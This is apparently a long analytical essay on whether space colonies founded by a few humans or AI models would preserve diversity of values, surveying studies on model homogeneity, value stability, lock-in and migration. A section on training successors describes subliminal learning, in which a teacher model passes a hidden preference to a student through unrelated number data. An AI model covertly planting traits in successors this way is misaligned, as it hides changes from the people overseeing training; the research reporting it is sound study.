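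A thousand founders are enough to preserve nearly all the diversity, even in a population of a trillion ems. If the thousand were a random sample and their clans were equal in size, the em population would keep 99.9 percent of H. Even if ten clans supplied half of all ems and the rest shared the other half equally, the effective number of founders would be about 40, which keeps more than 97 percent. Only rare views would be at much risk of being lost. A view that one person in a thousand holds would have a 37 percent chance of being absent from all the clans.

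But Hanson's thousand are not a random sample. He expects most ems to be very able, focused workaholics who love their jobs. A critical reviewer at Econlib (2016) asks why most ems would not be copies of the most "robot-like" people, humble workers with little personal life who serve without complaint. They disagree about how strong the selection would be, which matters more than the number of clans. If one person in ten puts work before everything else and all the clans descend from such people, H on that question falls from 0.18 to zero, whether there are a thousand clans or a million.

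The founders of Hanson's clans at least grew up separately. AI companies train their models on much of the same text and often use similar methods, so models with different names may not be independent founders.

### How alike are separately trained models?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as writing a motto for a social media page. Each model answered every request 50 times. Software then turned each answer into a list of numbers and scored how closely two lists matched, with 1 for a perfect match. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82 on average.

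Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers with different ideas would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured this with Jiang's data. Two answers to the same request typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore came from answering the same request in the same language and at a similar length. But Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remained.

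Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly by asking 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 percent of the answers used a river. Among answers that offered only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, which is less variety than an even split between two would give. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may have reproduced a common human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but they suspected that most submissions came from AI and did not use them as a baseline.

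In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models and human readers each picked out a fifth of the sentences in a document. On a typical document, two models shared 62 percent of their picks, and two readers shared 29 percent. Sentence position and length would predict 42 percent for models and 25 percent for readers. The most capable models agreed most, while the smallest agreed about as much as people do. Pairs of models from different countries agreed slightly more than pairs from the same country, which counts against the idea that each country's models form a separate lineage.

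These tests measure wording and judgement about texts. Two models could prefer the same metaphor but disagree about whether animals have rights, or write in different styles but hold the same views.

### Measured values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure values more directly. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. From these choices they estimated each model's utilities, numbers that represent how strongly it prefers each outcome. More capable models had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues hypothesize that this is because the models' training data overlaps.

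Agreement was even closer in *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026). The study gave ten models 3,000 real-world dilemmas and summarised each model's choices as scores on ten broad values. The scores correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, while people varied widely. Scores can correlate this closely even if two models choose differently in many dilemmas. People and models also ranked the values in much the same order, so part of the agreement may come from priorities that nearly everybody shares.

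*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that values differ between models, and between successive releases from the same family. Two models with the same brand name may therefore be less alike than a buyer would assume, and an archive that kept only the latest release from each family would lose some variety.

It is also unclear how far these tests measure something stable. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that a model's moral preferences could change with the phrasing of the options. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences and values shifted with its deployment context. Senders might take advantage of this by giving copies of one model different standing instructions. Those copies could govern differently, but they would still share whatever the instructions did not change.

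Models may not act on their stated preferences, either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single ranking predicted 94 percent of further choices by seven recent models, so their answers were highly consistent. But when Zhou and Ackerman tried to get better work from models by appealing to their preferences, it had no reliable effect, according to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026). *Knowing But Not Doing* likewise found only a weak match between the values models declared and those they acted on. Two models that give the same survey answers might still differ in what matters in a colony, such as how they allocate land, treat dissenters and respond to a crisis.

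A single model can also seem more diverse than it is. Suppose a model approves of private land 60 percent of the time and rejects it 40 percent of the time. Two copies would give different answers 48 percent of the time, although they have the same values. Every colony of a million copies would split about 60–40 in every vote on the question. No copy would consistently defend the minority view, so counting answers would greatly overstate the number of founders.

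### When founders are not independent

Shared training limits the benefit of adding more models. Suppose half of all pairs of models hold the same value system because of their common training, and the other half are as independent as two random people. The chance that two models differ then falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Even if a ship carried thousands of these models in equal shares, H would be at most 0.45, the same as with two independent founders. More generally, if common training makes a fraction c of pairs agree, the effective number of founders cannot exceed 1/c, which is 1.25 when c is 0.8.

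None of the studies measures c, the probability that two models share a value system. A text similarity of 0.8 or a correlation of 0.99 cannot be used in its place. Estimating c would require many value questions on which people at home disagree, a human sample for comparison, and a record of what the models did as well as what they said.

Developers may be able to give senders more variety than existing models have by deliberately training models to differ. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to situations outside the training. However, this was one experiment, and it measured stated choices. Ten models trained towards ten different value systems could provide more diversity than a thousand that all learned from the same text.

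## Do copied AI systems keep the values they started with?

A computer can copy an AI model's file exactly, and with enough error correction the file could stay the same for a billion years. The values a colony acts on are less secure, because a running copy may change as it learns, and its operators may eventually replace it with a newly trained successor. Engineers understand file copying very well. There is much less evidence about what a model keeps as it learns or passes on to a successor, and most of it concerns wording, stories and games.

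### Copying the file

A trained model is a long list of numbers, stored on a computer as bits (0s and 1s). When a computer copies the file, it can calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit. If the copy's checksum differs from the original's, the copy contains an error and the computer copies the file again. A 32-bit checksum would miss about one in four billion randomly damaged copies, and a longer one would miss far fewer.

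Checksums detect damage but cannot repair it if the original is gone. Majority voting can. The computer stores every bit three times and goes with the majority. If each stored bit is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the vote fails only when at least two of the three are wrong, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

Suppose p is one in a million and the model takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A single copy would contain about 16 million errors. A vote among three copies would leave about 48, and a vote among five would almost certainly leave none.

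New errors keep appearing, so the computer has to repeat the vote. Finnveden estimated how much storage would keep a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) intact for a billion years. He used a published failure rate for computer memory of about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day, and assumed a daily vote that corrects any bit in the minority. An unprotected bit has a 0.4 percent chance of lasting the whole time without an error. Keeping three copies of every bit would still leave a million or more errors in the petabyte, but keeping five would give it a 99.99 percent chance of having none. To guard against earthquakes and accidental deletion, Finnveden would keep five of these protected sets in different places, which takes 25 times the original storage.

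Somebody would have to supply electricity and replace worn-out hardware for all that time. A reader asked whether so much redundancy would weaken a civilisation against less careful rivals. Finnveden thought that protecting all of the civilisation's data this way would weaken it, but that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers, would take few resources.

### The case for very long stability

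Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, uses this reliability to argue that AGI would make it possible to create institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The essay says little about how likely anyone is to create such institutions.

Such an institution would store its values in documents and also in an AI system that understood its founders' aims, which it could start up and ask for a ruling whenever a hard case arose. By contrast, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never heard of. AI systems that shared the founders' aims would also do all the work, so the institution would never depend on disloyal staff or lose a leader to old age. If it also had overwhelming military and economic power, and kept copies of everything in many places, neither rebels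 nor natural disasters could easily destroy it.

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but a program that runs correctly can still change a system's values, because the system has to learn about the world to be useful. In people, values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions. If AI systems are similar, their values would be harder to protect than goals stored in a separate file, and new experiences could occasionally shift them. A goal can also change when the system's understanding of a concept does. For example, a system that has to preserve democracy may one day need to decide whether ten thousand copies of one mind should get ten thousand votes.

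Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest giving the most authority to systems that have learned the least since their last test. The institution would often reset its systems to a tested state and have fresh copies supervise any that needed long experience. For important decisions, it could start several copies of the original judge, present the evidence to each in a different order, and take a vote.

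Voting among copies protects against random changes in values for the same reason it protects against random errors in bits. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10 percent chance of its values changing, a majority will change only about 0.03 percent of the time. But copies of one model are likely to react to the same experience in the same way. If there is a 5 percent chance that some argument sways every copy, the vote fails at least 5 percent of the time, however many copies take part.

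An institution could keep its systems from encountering such arguments. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy or even technological progress. Values that would not survive careful thought could then last indefinitely because nobody was allowed to examine them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but they are less certain about their arguments on giving AI systems the intended goals and preventing drift. They think a society could, more likely than not, remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens. This is a judgement, and nobody has run an AI institution for even a decade. It also assumes that people first learn how to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do.

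Colonies would be harder to keep aligned than a single planet. An institution on one planet could send every difficult question to the same judges, but colonies thousands of light years apart would each have to decide for themselves. The essay proposes that every expedition could carry the same stable values and a procedure for settling any differences if two colonies later met.

### Learning, competition and influence

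Shulman has said that error-correcting codes "don't cover all changes that could derive from learning", but they can keep the original programs available for a very long time to evaluate later changes. Remmelt, who quotes this remark in an online exchange, counters that a probe cannot be adaptable enough to found a civilisation while its code stays fixed enough to check against the original. He adds that designs free to mutate would get better at gathering resources and multiplying, so a single group that launched one could overrun the careful majority.

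The first objection is weaker than it looks, because an original program could judge what a later version does even if their code differs. The point about competition is more serious, because stable colonies could lose influence to faster-growing rivals even if their own files never changed. Remmelt does not estimate how large the rivals' advantage would be.

Robin Hanson makes a broader version of this argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He says values have drifted throughout history in what looks like a random walk, with no obvious limit. In a simple random walk, the typical distance from the start doubles when the time quadruples. Hanson accepts that designers might protect an AI system's values by putting them in a small, separate part of the system and storing them redundantly. But a society's values also depend on who has influence, which changes through luck and competition.

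Suppose two value lineages share a colony and start with equal resources. Neither ever changes its values, but one lineage's resources grow 1 percent a year faster. After 500 years, it controls more than 99 percent of the colony's resources. If H weights each lineage by its resources, H has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.01, even though both lineages' files still pass every check.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this problem by assuming an institution powerful enough to prevent serious competition. Hanson thinks that attempting anything like a world government would be too difficult and dangerous for now. So they disagree more about whether anyone could control competition than about whether protected values would still face it. Hanson's historical evidence comes from people, who grow old, die and cannot restart an earlier version of themselves, so it is better evidence that power will keep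 changing hands than that an AI system's own values will drift.

### What exact copying cannot restore

A human colony can slowly regain lost diversity as people invent new values, but a colony of perfect copies cannot. If it starts with four of the ten value systems found at home, and all four multiply at the same rate, it will still have exactly those four after a million years.

Exact copying therefore stops drift but makes the original loss permanent. If a software colony corrected every copying error and reset any system whose values had changed through learning, new values could arise within it only if somebody deliberately created them. The number of lineages aboard at launch could then matter for as long as the colony lasted. In practice, how long the effect lasts depends on whether the running copies change.

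### Copying among agents on a wiki

In June 2026, AI agents taking a timed test left thousands of messages for one another on a small public wiki. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so it could influence later agents only through what it had written. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed 5,929 edits made under 1,201 usernames. They compared each choice with what the agent could have seen beforehand on the page it was editing and in a feed of recent edits across the whole wiki.

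Agents copied what they saw roughly in proportion to how common it was. When they chose an existing page to join, a page that took up a fifth of the recent feed received about a fifth of the choices. They also built their usernames mostly from parts of earlier ones, such as "Scout" and "Helper". The 1,201 names contained 4,128 parts in total, but only 256 different ones. A simple model in which newcomers invented 7 percent of the parts and copied the rest from recent names produced 252 different parts. Researchers have used the same kind of model to study the popularity of babies' names.

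For wording, De Marzo and colleagues studied 17 conventions, each with two competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of the test. In the 348 cases where the page favoured one form and the recent feed favoured the other, agents followed the page 72 percent of the time. Pages therefore became fairly internally consistent and different from one another. Two uses of a convention were 19 percentage points more likely to match if they came from the same page.

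Whoever wrote first on a page influenced everyone who came later, which resembles a founder effect. This could happen even if every agent were a copy of the same model. So colonies that received identical systems might develop different customs because of a few early choices that happened to be written down.

But the agents did not copy everything they saw. When a page contained only "confirmed", 14 percent still wrote "CONFIRMED". De Marzo and colleagues attribute this to habits that the agents already had. For forms A and B, they describe the probability of writing A as

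P(A) = a + (1 − a − b)ρ

Here ρ is A's share of the uses already on the page, a is the chance of writing A when the page contains only B, and b is the chance of writing B when it contains only A. The sum a + b measures how strongly existing habits compete with copying. It averaged 0.09 for names coined on the wiki and 0.28 for capitalisation, number format and similar habits.

The formula implies that a founder effect lasts longer when existing habits are weak. Suppose one page starts with only form A and another with only form B, and each new round of agents copies the round before. After five rounds, the share of form A on the two pages would still differ by 62 percentage points if a + b is 0.09, and by 19 points if it is 0.28. If values worked this way, the first residents' choices would last longest on questions that training had left open. On other questions, every colony that ran the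 same model would drift back towards the mix its training favoured.

The study measured wording habits, not values. Writing "R4" instead of "#4" makes no difference to an agent, but it might have reasons to resist a neighbour's view about how to treat prisoners. Usernames also correspond only roughly to agents, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. The records include what was available to the agents, but not what they read.

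### Cooperation across generations

An earlier experiment comes closer to values because it concerns generosity. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of twelve AI agents play a game in which each agent started with ten units of a resource. In every round, the agents formed pairs, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, who received twice that amount. Everyone would become richer if all the agents gave generously, but each could do better in the short run by keeping its units and accepting gifts. Agents never met the same partner twice, but they could see some of a partner's recent behavior.

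After twelve rounds, the six richest agents stayed and the others left. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and the game began again. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times for each of three models. On average, cooperation grew among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not among copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o.

Cooperation grew in only three of the five Claude runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 percent of its resources. In the other two, it gave away 44 and 47 percent. All five runs used the same model and instructions, so the first strategies differed only because of randomness in the model's answers. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group may need to start with a minimum level of generosity, or everyone will end up keeping their resources.

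This would be a founder effect among copies of one model, with small early differences leading to very different societies. But five runs are too few to be confident of that. If the first generation's generosity had no influence, the three most generous groups would still be the three successful ones one time in ten. The choice of model could also matter more than the first generation. Cooperation declined slightly in all five GPT-4o runs, so a colony of those agents would probably have followed the same path wherever it settled.

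Generosity in this game may also have been a tactic. The instructions told each agent to finish with as many units as possible, and giving can help with that if others reward it. The experiment also selected for wealth in every generation, so chance was not the only influence on which strategies survived.

All three models are now old. De Marzo and colleagues summarise later laboratory studies in which AI agents developed shared conventions and groups of more than a thousand were able to coordinate by following the majority. The finding most relevant to values is that, in some studies, conformity led groups into states that each agent would have rejected on its own. As with people, conformity would remove minority views much faster than the proportional copying on the wiki.

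### Stories passed along a chain

In a transmission chain, each participant receives what the previous one produced, changes it and passes it on. Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, used this method with stories. In most of their simulations, ten agents each wrote a story, read their neighbours' stories and wrote a new one, for ten generations.

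The stories within each generation became more alike. They also became less like those of the first generation, except when the agents were told simply to repeat what they received. Both changes were faster when every agent read every other agent's stories than when agents formed two groups or a circle. In a separate chain of 50 agents, the story stayed much the same from about the 14th agent to the 41st, and the word "magic" survived almost throughout.

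These results were preliminary. Perez and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the words in the stories, which can miss that two stories teach the same lesson in different words. But the comparison between networks suggests that dividing a colony into separate communities might slow the loss of variety, as it does among people.

A newer experiment shows that a contribution at the start can last. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided story creation into planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision. They compared chains of people, chains of AI agents, and mixed chains, with 333 human participants and 427 stories. Human judges found the stories from all-AI chains more creative than those from all-human chains, but the all-AI stories were less diverse.

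When one person planned the story and AI agents did everything else, the stories were as creative as those from all-AI chains and more diverse. The extra diversity lasted through the later AI stages. This may be because AI agents tended to keep and elaborate on what they received, while people more often removed or transformed it. If so, AI settlers might preserve an unusual idea from their colony's human planner longer than human settlers would.

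Having a person revise the story also increased diversity, as having a person plan it did, but revision made the stories somewhat less creative. A person who wrote or reviewed the story had much less effect. So the result does not show that the first contributor always matters most. Li and colleagues also studied only a few steps in writing fiction, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about moral commitments over many generations.

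### Training a successor

A colony that wants better systems may eventually train a new model, often partly on text that the old one produced. The new model learns from the old one rather than being a copy of it, so it can differ in ways that no checksum would detect. An earlier study of AI values found that successive releases from the same model family already differ in their measured values.

In subliminal learning, a successor model inherits a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a student model on only the numbers. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes named the one the teacher had been told to love, although the training data never mentioned that animal.

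Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, retrains a model with little computation by leaving the model's original numbers unchanged and training a small addition to them. The size of that addition depends on a setting called the rank. In most cases where a preference passed from teacher to student, the effect was strongest at middling ranks. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues retrained the whole model.

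The transfer of preferences also depended on context. In one test, a student model was trained on numbers produced by a teacher model that preferred wolves, and the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9 percent to 50 percent. When the researchers removed the standing instructions used during training, the share was only 13 percent. The effect never appeared for some animals, including dolphins, or in the model Llama 3.1.

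The title's claim goes further than the evidence in one respect. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and Nief and colleagues could not check whether LoRA explains those results because the models were retrained through OpenAI's service, whose workings are not disclosed. Nief and colleagues' experiments do show that hidden inheritance is unreliable in models that researchers can examine. A colony should not expect a successor to acquire its predecessor's values this way, but it cannot rule out that some preferences will pass unnoticed.

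Subliminal learning comes closer to values than the other results on successors because it concerns preferences. But a favourite animal, tree or band is much simpler than a view about justice, and a model can name a favourite without acting on it.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is a loss of quality and variety when each new model learns mainly from the output of earlier ones. Part of the cause is the same sampling error that produces founder effects, since rare content may be missing from a successor's training text. This sampling error hardly matters with enough text, because something that appears once in a million passages would still appear about a thousand times in a billion.

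A preference for common answers can nearly eliminate a minority view when AI systems are trained on the output of earlier ones. Suppose a model has learned that 60 percent of people hold view A and 40 percent hold view B (odds of 3 to 2). Many systems have a setting that makes likely answers even more likely. If the setting squares the odds, the model's output favours A by 9 to 4, or 69 percent, and a successor trained only on this output learns that figure. If every successor is trained and used in the same way, the share rises to 84 percent in the second, 96 percent in the third and 99.8 percent in the fourth. Even a million pages of training text would not prevent this, because the setting favours A however much text the model produces.

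The dispute over model collapse is largely about what future models will train on. Those who expect serious losses usually assume that AI output replaces human text. Critics reply that developers can keep the human text and add AI output to it. In the example, if half of every successor's training text is the original human record and half is its predecessor's output, the share holding A levels off at 75 percent, so the minority view becomes less common but does not disappear.

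Research on model collapse mostly measures the accuracy and variety of models' output. A successor model could write duller prose without changing its values, or write equally varied prose after losing a minority view. To find out whether values survive, researchers would need to give every model in a chain the same moral choices and compare what each one chose.

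## Can contact or later settlers undo the first founding?

Contact can restore many of the values that a small founding party fails to bring, provided those values survive elsewhere and people in the colony adopt them. Later settlers can even replace the first population altogether. But a place that is already full is hard to enter, and nobody knows how well that would protect the first settlers of a planet or star system.

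### How many migrants does it take?

Gene flow is the movement of genes between populations, and geneticists usually work out its effects with Wright's island model. The model has many islands with N members each. In every generation, a fraction m of each island's members are migrants from the other islands, so Nm migrants arrive on each island. Migration makes the islands more alike, which eventually balances the tendency of drift to make them differ.

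For values, the calculation is the same as the earlier one for innovation, with migrants in place of innovators. FST is the chance that two islanders' values trace back to the same person before either trail leaves the island, which is 1/(1 + 2Nm). For genes, which come in pairs, the formula becomes

FST ≈ 1/(1 + 4Nm)

| Migrants per generation (Nm) | FST for genes | FST for values |
|---|---|---|
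| 0.1 (one every ten generations) | 71% | 83% |
| 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 4.8% |

A single migrant per generation therefore keeps 80 percent of genetic diversity within the islands, whatever their population. One migrant is a far smaller share of a million people than of a hundred, but drift is weaker in the larger population by the same factor.

The rule assumes many islands of equal size, migrants as likely to come from the farthest island as from the nearest, and variants that give no advantage. It also describes only the final balance. If colonies of 10,000 people each receive one migrant per generation, values take about 2,300 generations to move halfway to that balance, so young colonies could stay far from it for most of their history.

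When the model is applied to values, travellers count as migrants only if other people learn from them. If nine in ten newcomers adopt local views and the tenth passes on the views of home, ten arrivals count as one migrant.

### Contact moves variety around

Suppose ten large colonies each hold a different value system, and everyone within a colony agrees. In each generation, 5 percent of the people in every colony adopt the values of a person picked at random from all ten colonies. After 20 generations, H inside each colony has risen from zero to 0.78. Residents of different colonies disagree 91 percent of the time, down from 100 percent, and FST has fallen from 100 percent to 13 percent.

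Throughout the exchange, two people picked at random from all ten colonies disagree 90 percent of the time. The exchange makes each colony more varied and the colonies more alike, but adds no variety overall.

So contact can make some colonies less varied. In the earlier chain of thirty colonies, H was 0.86 in the first and 0.19 in the thirtieth. If all thirty mixed thoroughly, H would become 0.56 everywhere, raising variety in the last colony but reducing it in the first. A value system that had vanished from every colony would return only if the home population still held it and joined the exchange, or if somebody thought of it again.

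### Messages and software updates

Values can also spread by radio, without travellers. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), the astronomer Milan Ćirković sorts settlements by how long signals take to travel between them. Signals take minutes or hours within the solar system, a delay he considers trivial, and years or decades between neighbouring stars, which he compares to the delays that ancient empires had to manage. He expects distance to cut societies off in a way that might justify fears of conflict only when signals take millennia, as they do across a galaxy, or millions of years, as they do between galaxies.

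Contact can make societies alike even when messages take a long time to arrive. If a colony a thousand light years away steadily adopts what it hears from home, it will come to resemble home as it was a thousand years earlier. If values at home hardly change, the delay makes little difference in the end. The delay matters more for anything that needs a reply, such as an argument, a negotiation or an order that the colony disobeys.

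A colony can also ignore a message much more easily than it can ignore a shipload of people. Ćirković expects fanatical movements to spread across space by radio or self-reproducing software, since both take fewer resources than war. He also expects societies to become much better at resisting them, as computers have with viruses. The same defences could keep out good ideas. Conformity would also soon eliminate a view that only a few colonists picked up from a broadcast.

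The number of senders matters as much as the number of listeners. Suppose a large colony is split equally among ten value systems, and in each round of learning 5 percent of the colonists adopt the one a broadcaster on Earth recommends. After 50 rounds, 93 percent hold it and H has fallen from 0.9 to 0.13. Other colonies that listen to the same broadcaster end up with the same majority, so variety falls both within and between colonies. A colony that began with a single, different value system would become more varied at first, with H reaching 0.5 after about 14 rounds, but most of its colonists would also end up adopting the broadcaster's value system.

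A software update could undo the first founding in one step. If every colony runs an AI system and installs the same replacement, systems that had diverged for centuries would become identical. Updates would preserve variety only if the centre sent many different models or the colonies sent models to each other.

### Founder takes all

The biologists Jonathan Waters, Ceridwen Fraser and Godfrey Hewitt proposed in 2013 that the first arrivals in an empty habitat often keep it because they fill it. Their "founder takes all" hypothesis explains that neighbouring populations can stay genetically distinct even when individuals travel between them, because newcomers find no room to settle and breed.

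Bull kelp, a large seaweed, grows in two genetically distinct sectors at Turakirae Head in New Zealand. Researchers suggest that a large earthquake cleared the shore, that two separate groups of kelp recolonised it at about the same time, and that each group, once dense, kept the other out. The single-coloured sectors in bacterial colonies form in much the same way.

Blocking also means that low gene flow is poor evidence of isolation. Geneticists can use the island formula to estimate migration from FST, but the estimate includes only migrants who left descendants, and many more may have arrived and left none. Likewise, a colony with few foreign ideas may have received many messages from outside without adopting the ideas in them.

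Even without active blocking, a newcomer's values are unlikely to take over a full colony. When no variant has an advantage, the chance that one eventually takes over equals its starting share. Someone who joins twenty founders on landing day has a 1 in 21 chance that the whole colony will eventually hold their values. If they arrive after the colony has grown to a million, the chance is about one in a million.

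The founders' head start protects them well against variants that spread no better than their own, but poorly against variants with even a small advantage. In the standard theory, a newcomer's variant that spreads 1 percent faster per generation has about a 2 percent chance of taking over, however large the colony is. With fifty such arrivals, the odds are better than even that one takes over.

Replacement is common when something removes the first population. New Zealand once had its own lineage of sea lions, which died out after people arrived in about 1280. Catherine Collins, Nicolas Rawlence and colleagues found evidence in ancient DNA that sea lions from the subantarctic islands to the south then moved in. This timing fits the idea that the first lineage had been keeping them out.

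In human populations, later arrivals have often displaced the first settlers. Indigenous Siberians today, for example, descend largely from groups that arrived after the last ice age, not from the people who lived near Lake Baikal 24,000 years ago.

### Would separate settlements fight?

Distant colonies may grow apart if contact between them is weak. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued in 2018 that this would be disastrous. Torres drew on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who later argued against large-scale expansion into space in *Dark Skies* (2020). In Torres's account, settlers would evolve into many species with different bodies, minds, religions and politics. No central government could keep the peace among them over such distances, so each would live in fear of the others even when not at war. Torres based this picture on Thomas Hobbes's description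 of life without a state.

Ćirković replies that natural selection produced aggression, and that beings who were no longer biological would probably lose it. Minds that run as software could copy themselves easily and would have no genes to pass on and no shortage of room. He accepts that they could still have conflicting goals, but thinks that anyone who expects those conflicts to turn into wars has to show why.

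This is the weakest part of his reply, because he relies on selection elsewhere in the same article. He argues that absurd value systems would be rare by comparing a civilisation that wants only paperclips with one that wants only spaceships, and concludes that the spaceship makers would win and fill the universe with their values. If competition can decide between those two, selection has not ended, and it could also favour willingness to fight.

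Ćirković's argument about variety is stronger. He points out that technology could also produce very different kinds of people on Earth, where enemies are much easier to reach. If variety inevitably leads to war, Torres's reasoning would justify suppressing it on Earth too. Ćirković argues that history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity.

Distance alone need not make space colonies differ if every ship carries copies of one AI model and each colony corrects errors and installs the same updates. Ćirković, however, calls it "rather indisputable" that settling space would produce diversity, so he and Torres disagree only about the consequences. The wars Torres describes and the flourishing variety Ćirković describes both require settlers who vary at the start or change later.

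### Taking a settled star system

Whether first arrivals keep what they claim depends partly on how hard it is to take. Ćirković expects defenders to have an overwhelming advantage because they know their own system, have supplies close by, and can gather their forces in one place. If they were losing, they could destroy whatever the attackers had come for. Attackers would also have little reason to try, because even if settlers held 99 percent of the galaxy's stars, billions would remain undefended. He gives no calculations for the defenders' advantage and says nobody has made a serious strategic study of the subject.

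An invasion fleet also has to slow down. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that the fleet cannot count on finding equipment at its destination to stop it, so it has to carry braking fuel and use more energy at the start to accelerate that fuel. A projectile that crashes into its target needs no braking fuel. The first settlers needed it too, but they have an advantage as defenders because nobody resisted their landing and they have since had time to build.

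Destroying a colony may therefore be much easier than conquering it. A projectile travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light from a star ten light years away would arrive only 37 days after the light from its launch, so the colony would have little warning. Such an attack could empty the system for later settlers, as extinction did on New Zealand's coast, but it would not by itself spread the attacker's values.

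Ćirković makes an exception for opponents with very unequal technology, though he thinks such a gap is unlikely between human groups. Early colonies could be such a case. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 100 years to reach a star ten light years away. A second ship that left 50 years later at half the speed of light would take 20 years, arriving 30 years before the first. Its settlers would have a newer industry to build on, and the people who set out first would find the place already settled.

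### Early colonies and later powers

Within the solar system, a first colony may depend on the people it left behind. A town on Mars that imports its medicines and computer chips can hardly reject its supplier's values. Readers of King's essay on Mars raised this concern, predicting that control of the space between the Earth and the Moon would matter more than control of Mars. One response was that the same person would probably control both, in which case the distinction hardly matters. Very capable AI could also shorten a dependence that would otherwise last decades, since it might make large-scale settlement possible within about ten years.

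Rocket launch capacity is already very unequal. Notes to a podcast episode in *ForeWord* (2026), the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, put the possible American share of world capacity at about 99 percent once SpaceX's Starship is flying. They list advantages that an early lead in industry might bring, including scarce orbital slots, more practice, and less need to launch material from Earth. They also list ways rivals could respond, from jamming and hacking to strikes on launch sites. Because launch sites are on Earth, a lead in space still depends on holding territory here.

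*How to make the future better* warns that one country or company could use the solar system's resources to become more powerful than the rest of the world combined. That would be enough to overtake any small colony, and perhaps to decide who settles everywhere else. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubts that one actor could dominate permanently, because power and data are hard to send over planetary distances and radiation constantly damages equipment. These problems would slow an early leader's rivals as well as the leader, so they are a better argument against rapid dominance than against a lead that grows over decades.

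The law could also make first claims less secure. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 limits the territorial expansion of states and requires them to oversee private companies. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) discusses these rules alongside the physical limits on governing other star systems. *How to make the future better* proposes an international understanding that the treaty forbids anyone from keeping resources simply because they seized them. It also describes how the satellite organisation Intelsat began with interim agreements, which made countries other than the United States more willing to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later. A settlement treaty with an expiry date could similarly keep the founders' rules from becoming permanent, but only if somebody could still enforce the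 expiry when the date arrived.

### When a local founding becomes global

A founding has lasting effects far beyond its own colony if three conditions hold. The colony, or whoever launched it, must supply most of the founders elsewhere before rivals do, the settled territory must be easier to hold than to take, and the values there must resist both internal change and outside influence. A colony that founds no others remains one settlement among many, even if it preserves its values perfectly. Founding thousands of colonies isn't enough either if they keep learning from other lineages, because their values gradually mix and the early lead fades.

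How star systems are divided affects which founders matter. Forethought's 2025 essay on path-dependence points out that a rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. If star systems were easy to defend, either advantage could last indefinitely. An agreed division could prevent a single winner, but its designers would have the founders' influence instead.

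The same essay argues that nobody needs permanent control at the start. A government that can secure ten years in power might use them to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on, which the essay calls "lock-in escape velocity". But longer terms are not enough unless the risk of losing power in each term also falls. If that risk stays at 10 percent, the government's chance of surviving ten terms, about 10,000 years in all, is only 35 percent. If it starts at 10 percent and halves with each term, the chance of keeping power forever is about 81 percent. The outcome therefore depends on whether the government's control becomes safer faster than new dangers appear. The essay offers reasons to think it could, but no measurements.

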